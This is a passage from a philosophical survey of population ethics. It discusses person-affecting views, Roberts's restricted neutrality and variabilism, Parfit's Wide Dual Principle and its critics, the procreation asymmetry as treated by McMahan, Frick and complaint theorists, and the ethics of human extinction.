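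Roberts (2025) gives the reasoning behind this in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*. Under what she calls the existence condition, one outcome is worse than another only if somebody who does or will exist in it is worse off there than in some available outcome, which may be a third one. So Paula's absence cannot make an outcome worse, since she does not exist in that outcome. The outcome with Paula at 5 can be worse than the one without her, because the outcome with Paula at 10 was available. On the resulting view, which Roberts calls "restricted neutrality", adding happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, provided that no available outcome is better for any of them. She allows looser versions of the proviso, such as one that ignores morally impermissible alternatives.

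Roberts can also use restricted neutrality to answer the charge of greediness. Broome's argument depends on the premise that adding Cain at level 1 does not make things worse. Roberts can deny this when Cain could have had 3. She can then rank the world without Cain first, the equal world second and the world with Cain at 1 last, and Eve's loss counts in full. This ranking fits her verdict on another case, in which George drops from 10 to 1 so that a new person, Jill, can exist at 11. Total wellbeing rises from 10 to 12, but Roberts judges the outcome worse.

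The existence condition does not produce a cycle in Case Two either. In each of the three outcomes, somebody could have lived twenty years longer, so the condition allows any of the outcomes to be worse than another, but it does not imply that any of them is. Ranking them would require further principles.

Whether a world with Paula at 5 is worse than a world without her depends on whether anyone could have given her 10. This dependence is the main drawback, and Parfit had already refused to accept it. Roberts compares only outcomes that are available in the same case, and she notes that Broome disputes this restriction.

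Roberts's view is close to common sense as a guide to choice. In 1996 Broome described a couple who could have no child, a child at level 1 or the same child at level 2. Intuitively, he said, they should not have the child at level 1, but it does not matter which of the other two options they choose. If level 2 were impossible, it would not matter whether they had the child at level 1 or had no child. Roberts defends this pattern, but Broome was describing what the couple should do. The pattern is harder to accept as a claim about value, because two worlds containing exactly the same lives could compare differently with a childless world just because one of them had an extra option that nobody took.

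### Existential benefits and the Wide Dual Principle

Because Clare's child could not have lived longer, restricted neutrality also doesn't support the view that she makes things worse. The Wide Principle does support it, but only if people can benefit from being caused to exist. Narveson denied this, and others who deny it often assume that an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us.

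Parfit, following McMahan, rejected that assumption. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good in itself, not because of that comparison. He argued similarly about harm. Suppose that Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. It would be worse if Sam existed, because his life would be bad for him and his non-existence would not be. This explanation doesn't require a non-existent Sam who is better off. Similarly, a good life is good for the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. Rabinowicz goes further, holding that a life can be better for someone than non-existence. This doesn't imply that never existing would have been worse for that person, because the comparison holds only if the person exists.

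In 1984 Parfit rejected the wide principle because, once existential benefits count, it seemed to lead back to the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2017 he replied with the Wide Dual Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total sum of benefits, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. One person at level 100 is therefore better than ten other people at level 10, since the sum is the same and the one person gets more than any of the ten.

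When the two considerations conflict, we have to weigh them. In Parfit's Case Ten, the alternatives are:

| Outcome | Number of people | Level of each | Sum of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Z | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, is a hundred times better for people together, but A is a thousand times better for each person. Parfit thought it plausible that the benefit to each person matters more and that A is better, so the principle does not force us to prefer Z.

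Accepting the Wide Dual Principle means giving up Narveson's slogan. The principle implies that two million people at level 100 are better than one million at level 100, even if the second million do nothing for the first. It therefore preserves little of the thought that draws some people to person-affecting views, that a childless couple deprive nobody of anything. Parfit also gave no general rule for weighing the total benefit against the benefit to each person. He said that a much greater total benefit outweighs a slightly greater benefit to each person, and vice versa, but he left open whether a population at level 100 is better than one twice as large at level 75. He also set aside all outcomes in which some people are better off than others, and every real outcome is of this kind.

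In *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, Masny (2019) argues that the Repugnant Conclusion returns once we try to supply a rule for weighing benefits to people together against benefits to each person. Suppose that Z contains 10 trillion people instead of 100 billion. Z is then ten thousand times better for people together, while A is still only a thousand times better for each. If a tenfold advantage made A better in Case Ten, the same advantage should make this larger Z better.

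Masny considers three ways of avoiding this. We could say that benefits to each always win, but then one person at level 80 would be better than a million at level 79. We could give benefits to each more weight, but then a larger number at level 1 would still outweigh them. Or we could say that no sum of benefits makes up for lives that are more than ten times worse. This looks more promising until we compare three populations:

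- a thousand people at level 100
- a million people at level 10
- a billion people at level 1

At each step down the list, people are ten times worse off and the sum is a hundred times greater, so each population is better than the one before. But people in the last population are a hundred times worse off than those in the first, so the limit makes the first better than the last. These rankings form a cycle like the one Parfit used against the narrow principle.

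Under the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is better only "in one way", so the principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion only when combined with a rule for weighing the different ways. Some rules avoid both the conclusion and the cycle. For instance, each extra happy life might add less value than the one before, with a limit on how much value numbers alone can add. But then the value of creating someone would depend on how many other people exist, which fits badly with the idea that we create a good life because it is good for the person who lives it.

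Masny prefers a simpler rule, which compares the two ratios directly and ranks the outcome with the larger advantage as better. On this rule, the population at level 75 is better than the one half its size at level 100, because its sum is 1.5 times as great and its members' lives are worse by a factor of only 1.33. Matching the million people in A takes a trillion people at level 1, compared with only a billion on the total view. Masny thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept with this larger number and a principle that takes account of how good each life is. The larger number may soften the conclusion, but anyone who thinks that no number of such lives could be better than A will object as much as before.

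### People who split in two

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a smaller advantage of narrower person-affecting views than it seems. In the paper's example, Anna can either live at wellbeing level 80, or live at 70 until surgeons divide her brain between two replicas of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each live at 100. If they count as extra people, many person-affecting views require or at least permit us not to split Anna. Yet splitting seems better for her, since each of them continues her mental life as fully as she could wish, and it is good for them too. If they do not count as extra, their wellbeing counts like anyone else's, and views that add up wellbeing can require us to keep splitting happy people until the world is full of lives barely worth living. Thornley finds this about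 as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion. A defender could refuse to add up wellbeing this way, or deny that Anna gains by splitting, but would then need another account of what is good for her.

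## Why would it be wrong to create a miserable life but not to withhold a happy one?

The procreation asymmetry is easier to believe than to explain. If the misery in a life is a reason not to create it, why isn't the happiness in a life a reason to create it? McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, sets out the puzzle as an argument:

1. Creating a miserable person is bad for that person, even if never existing would not have been better for them.
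2. There is a moral reason not to do what is bad for someone in this way.
3. So there is a reason not to create a miserable person.

If we replace "miserable" with "happy" and "bad" with "good", the same reasoning gives us a reason to create happy people. McMahan thought we must resist this conclusion. If this reason is as strong as the reason not to create miserable people, it may be worse to fail to create a happy person than to kill an existing one, because a whole life usually contains more good than what remains of a life already under way.

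One response is to deny, as Narveson did, that creating people can be good or bad for them. But then we have no reason, for the child's own sake, to avoid creating a child who will suffer. Some early writers accepted this and added that we would have to end such a child's life as soon as it began. McMahan answered that the child may suffer greatly before anyone can end its life.

### Counting only actual people

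Moral actualism is the view that only people who do or will actually exist count morally. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) state it as the rule that an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as the outcome of any alternative. If a couple create a miserable child, the child is actual and they could have done better by it, but if they decline to create a happy child, no actual person is worse off.

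Actualism has a problem because who is actual depends on what we do. Suppose the couple decide not to have a child who would be miserable. That child never becomes actual, so actualism implies that having the child would not have been wrong.

In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) gives a case in which we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If only actual people count, then whichever one we create, only that person's agony counts, and we should have created the other. Yet it seems obvious that we should create J.

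Daniel Cohen defends actualism by distinguishing what is in fact right from what an agent should choose without knowing which people will be actual. He holds that wrongness comes in degrees and that the agent should choose the act with the least expected wrongness. This favours creating J, but Campbell and Kaczmarek reply that the agent still knows that this act will turn out to be wrong and that the alternative would have been permissible.

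They add their own problem, about a woman named after Boonin's Wilma. This Wilma has a disease that would make any child of hers miserable, though having even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. A costly cure would allow the same child, Pebbles, to have a happy life.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
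| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off having Pebbles without the cure. So staying childless is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and this is also wrong because the cure would have raised their total from 11 to 12. She can avoid wrongdoing only by taking the cure and having a happy child, which lowers her own welfare by 8. But under the asymmetry, she was supposed to be free not to have a happy child.

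Caspar Hare and Jack Spencer have proposed revisions of actualism, but Campbell and Kaczmarek show that these also forbid Wilma from staying childless. They construct two further versions that let her stay childless, but find that both would permit her to create an extremely miserable child for the slightest benefit to herself.

Many rival theories allow Wilma to stay childless, but Campbell and Kaczmarek note a difficulty Teruji Thomas has raised for some of them. Suppose a theory would require her to have the miserable Pebbles if no cure existed, because her gain of 2 exceeds Pebbles's misery of 1. If she has to destroy the cure before she can stay childless, then once she has destroyed it, the theory will require her to have the miserable child. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this by denying that anyone must create a miserable person for a parent's benefit.

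### Complaints

A miserable child can complain that its parents created it, but a happy child who never exists cannot complain. On this approach, we consider the complaints of the people who would exist if we acted, so it is wrong to create a miserable child whether or not anyone does so. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, traces such theories to the idea that we have a reason to avoid giving people grounds for complaint but no reason to give them grounds for gratitude.

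A complete theory must also say what happens when complaints conflict. Joe Horton holds that we should act in a way to which nobody can reasonably object. Roughly, a person can object to an act if an alternative would have been better for them, would not have reduced total wellbeing in certain specified ways, and would not itself have given anyone else a reasonable objection. Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, tests this view on three options:

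| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | never exists |
| B | 49 | 49 |
| C | never exists | 100 |

Bobby can object to B, because he would have had 100 in C. Amy cannot object to A, because only B is better for her, and Bobby can object to B. So Horton's view permits A and C but forbids B. This is hard to accept, because it means we may create Amy with a life barely worth living, but may not create her with a much better life alongside Bobby, even though the two would be equally well off.

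Thornley suggests a reply for Horton. Suppose that we can create nobody, Amy at 99, or Amy at 100. It may seem permissible to create nobody but slightly wrong to create Amy at 99, so an option can be wrong just because a better one was available for the same person. But creating nobody leaves nobody with a poor life, whereas in the case of Amy and Bobby, the theory permits us to leave Amy at 1 and forbids us to give her 49.

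Abelard Podgorski's theory compares options in pairs. A person has a complaint against an option if they are worse off in it than in the other, or if they are miserable in it and don't exist in the other. A happy person who exists in only one option provides an "answer", which offsets complaints against that option. One option defeats the other if the complaints against it are weaker after subtracting any answers.

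Suppose first that we can either give Amy a welfare of 100, or give her 0 and create Bobby with a welfare of 2. Amy's complaint against the second option has a strength of 100, and Bobby's answer has a strength of only 2. Her complaint is stronger by 98, so we must choose the first option.

Now suppose that we could also create Bobby alone, with a welfare of 1. Podgorski rules out an option only if some other option defeats both it and every option it defeats. Giving Amy 0 and Bobby 2 defeats creating Bobby alone, since Bobby is slightly better off. Giving Amy 100 does not defeat creating Bobby alone, because no one exists in both outcomes and neither life is bad. So nothing now rules out giving Amy 0 and Bobby 2. Thornley objects that Amy's complaint is just as strong as before, and that we may now ignore it only because we could have made Bobby's life slightly worse.

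These results depend on how Horton and Podgorski settle conflicts, and someone else may find a better rule. The non-identity problem is a more general difficulty, since a person who lives for thirty happy years cannot complain that someone else would have lived for seventy. According to Aaron, Horton and others accept that their theories can't explain why we should create the longer life.

Aaron appeals to a reason to prevent whatever is bad for individuals, rather than to complaints. One such bad is the misfortune of falling short of what a human life can be. A thirty-year life falls further short than a seventy-year life, so we have more reason not to create it. He still denies that we have any reason to promote what is good.

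### Roberts on losses

Roberts's variabilism counts a person's loss only in outcomes where that person exists. A person suffers a loss when an outcome is worse for them than another the agent could have brought about. In her 2025 conference draft, Roberts renames the view the loss distinction thesis.

| Child | Wellbeing if created | If not created | Where the child has a loss | Does the loss count? |
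|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | +10 | never exists | where the child never exists | No |
| Miserable | −10 | never exists | where the child exists | Yes |

Roberts's account requires us to compare existing with never existing. The miserable child has a loss because never existing would have been better for it, and by the same reasoning never existing is worse for the happy child. McMahan and many others reject such comparisons. Thornley adds that if existing is better for the happy child, we may be tempted to conclude that we should create it whenever this makes nobody worse off. Roberts can reply that a loss makes an act wrong only if the person who bears it exists when that act is chosen. This reply is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to accept the asymmetry.

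McMahan has pressed Roberts on this point with what she calls the parity argument. The miserable child and the happy child both matter for their own sakes, and both have a great deal at stake in whether they exist. So if the first child's misery counts against creating it, the second child's happiness should count in favour. Roberts accepts the premises but not the conclusion. The miserable child incurs its loss in an outcome where it exists, while the happy child incurs its loss in one where it never exists, and she replies that McMahan begs the question if he assumes this makes no difference. She finds the distinction natural, since we don't have to have children, but if we do, we should make things better for them rather than worse.

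Roberts complicates this by holding that a gain counts if it reverses a loss that counts. So the miserable child's gain from never existing counts, even though the child never exists in the outcome where the gain occurs. McMahan can ask why an absent child's gain should count when an absent child's loss does not. Roberts answers that the gain removes a loss the child would otherwise live with. Her answer explains how the parts of her view fit together, but it will seem arbitrary to anyone who doubts the asymmetry.

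In his other argument, McMahan imagines that we could populate a distant planet. It is statistically certain that a great many of the settlers would be happy, say at +10, and that far fewer would be miserable, at −10. If happiness never counts in favour of creating people, nothing offsets the misery, and populating the planet seems wrong. McMahan thinks we are required to populate it, and Roberts agrees that doing so must at least be permissible.

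Roberts defends the gamble as permissible by considering the possible settlers one at a time. Before we choose, each has a very high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. Roberts compares this with a risky choice on behalf of your own child, who will have a wellbeing of zero if you do nothing. You may take a risk that will very probably give the child a much better life, even if there is a small chance of a terrible one. On this argument, the gamble is permissible because it is a good one for each person, and one person's happiness doesn't have to make up for another's misery.

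This works best if every settler really faces the same gamble. If some would be miserable because of the genes they were conceived with, those people never had a chance of happiness. The gamble looks good for them only because we do not know which of the possible settlers they are.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick agrees with Roberts that the asymmetry cannot depend on dividing people into those who matter and those who don't. He thinks the mistake is to treat wellbeing as something we should produce as much of as possible. Other values do not work like this. For example, we have strong reasons to treat people justly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

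His main comparison, like Narveson's, is with promises. We have a reason not to make a promise that we will be unable to keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it, since our reasons to keep promises are conditional on having made them. Similarly, Frick argues, our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence:

1. It matters that people have wellbeing only because people themselves matter.
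2. People matter because of properties they have, such as the capacity to have reasons and choose their ends.
3. Someone who never exists in an outcome has no properties there.
4. So it is of no moral concern that this person lacks happiness in that outcome, and there is no reason to create people just because they would be happy.

The same argument applies to misery. If someone who never exists has no properties, it should not matter morally that this person avoids misery, and so we have no reason to be glad that we did not create a miserable child. McMahan raised a version of this objection in 1981 against Jonathan Bennett, who had mocked philosophers for deploring situations in which "some happiness lacks a person". If we applaud a decision not to have a miserable child, McMahan asked, aren't we welcoming a situation in which some misery lacks a person?

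Frick can answer that the reason against creating the miserable child comes from the outcome in which the child exists and suffers. Critics reply that a happy child also exists in one outcome, and its flourishing there could equally be a reason to bring that outcome about. To block this reply, Frick has to say that our reasons concerning people's wellbeing are only reasons to avoid failing them. That is plausible for promises, because keeping a promise seems to achieve nothing of moral value beyond not breaking it, but it is much less plausible that a good life has no value beyond not being a bad one.

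Frick's theory has an advantage over complaint theories because it allows him to say that a woman should have the happier of two possible children, although she need not have either. He proposes that if we are going to create one of two people, we should create the one for whose sake we can better meet the standard that every life should go well. The proposal requires the same standard for both children. If a genetic condition limits how good one child's life can be, and the standard for that child is "as good as possible for this child", a poor life could meet it in full.

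### What the good in a life counts for

Parfit objected to any view on which existence can harm people but cannot benefit them. He thought that if a life of suffering is bad for someone whatever the alternative, we cannot plausibly deny that a happy life is good for someone in the same way. It would be consistent, however, to treat both harms and benefits as comparative, so that nothing can harm or benefit a person unless the alternative would have been better or worse for that same person.

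This is decisive against people who explain the asymmetry by denying that there are existential benefits. It is less damaging to Roberts, who treats both as comparative, or to Frick, who can allow that a happy life is good for the person created. They place the asymmetry in our reasons instead. Parfit's reply to complaint theories is also relevant to their views. He argued that if we create happy people, they have reason to be grateful. He granted that it may matter more to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude, but held that this could only be a difference of degree.

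McMahan argues that the good in a life must count for something, because every life contains some pain. If pain counted against creating a person and happiness counted for nothing, it would be wrong to have any child unless other people benefited enough. David Benatar defends a similar conclusion. Most supporters of the asymmetry believe that having a happy child is permissible, so they must accept that the child's happiness can cancel its pain. McMahan asks why happiness should have this "canceling" role but no "reason-giving" one, and in 2009 he did not know of an answer.

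One answer is to judge a life as a whole. A person who is glad to be alive has no complaint about existing, even after a painful illness. If we already accept that morality is about avoiding complaints, this explains why happiness cancels pain without giving us a reason to create more happiness. Aaron's theory has more trouble here because he allows that some human potential may always go unfulfilled. If that misfortune counts against creating a life and the good in the life does not count in favour, there seems to be a reason against creating anyone.

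McMahan turned to a weaker asymmetry, on which we have a reason to create happy people but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones. He first derived it from the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. Frick objects that this view is too general to explain the asymmetry. Our reasons not to create miserable lives seem as strong as our reasons not to make existing people miserable, but our reasons to create happy lives seem far weaker than our reasons to benefit existing people.

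The version that McMahan now accepts allows for this. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest, where the harms and benefits are of equal size:

1. the reason not to harm someone who will exist anyway
2. the reason not to cause the same harm by creating someone
3. the reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway
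4. the reason to give the same benefit by creating someone

He thinks the two reasons about harm are equally strong, or nearly so. The reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway is considerably stronger than the reason to create a happy person, because the existing person will be worse off without the benefit.

The weaker asymmetry also faces objections. It seems to imply that creating some number of happy people could matter more than saving an existing person's life, which McMahan in 2009 found very difficult to believe. Roberts similarly asks whether anyone could make up for letting a two-year-old's wellbeing fall from 10 to zero by having twenty more children.

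McMahan also sees a risk that giving harms extra weight could make it wrong to create people whose lives are only just worth living. The reason not to create many such people could then outweigh the reason not to create one miserable person, a kind of result that Gustaf Arrhenius calls a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan thinks his view may avoid this result, and still considers the view the most plausible available.

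### Human extinction

Whether happiness gives us a reason to create people matters most when the alternative is creating nobody at all. Parfit imagined that we could all live for a thousand years, but would then be unable to have children. If everyone chose this, human history would end, but nobody would be worse off. The strictest person-affecting principles imply that this would be neither bad nor wrong. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

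McMahan calls extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. According to Roberts, he supports this with a case from Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but leaves them all infertile. In Roberts's version, present people have a wellbeing of 8 without the pill and 10 with it, and many future people would have had 10 if the pill had not been taken. If we take the pill, everyone who ever lives is better off for it. McMahan argues that if taking it still makes things worse, this must be because of the people who will never exist, who matter for their own sakes and would have benefited from good lives.

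Roberts accepts that these people matter and that existence would have benefited them. But she argues that McMahan also needs the claim that their losses count in an outcome where they never exist. Without that claim, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, other things being equal. In Glover's case, present people gain from taking the pill, so on Roberts's view taking it cannot make the outcome worse and may well make it better.

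McMahan's weaker asymmetry gives us a reason to prevent extinction, but he sees a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. He might hope that, because there are so many possible future people, a weak reason to create each one adds up to a strong reason overall. But Roberts rejects this kind of addition in the case of the twenty children.

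Frick instead argues that the asymmetry is compatible with concern for humanity's long-term survival. He appeals to humanity's "final value", the idea that it is worth preserving for its own sake. This gives us a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on how many happy people there will be, so it does not require anyone to have more children than humanity needs to survive.

Like the distant planet, any real future would contain some miserable people. Roberts holds that we may still work for humanity's survival, because the gamble is a good one for each possible person. But she says that a populated planet with some miserable settlers is a worse outcome than an empty one, however many happy settlers there are. By the same reasoning, if nobody who exists anyway would be affected, a long and mostly happy human future would be worse than extinction so long as it contained some people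 whose lives were not worth living.
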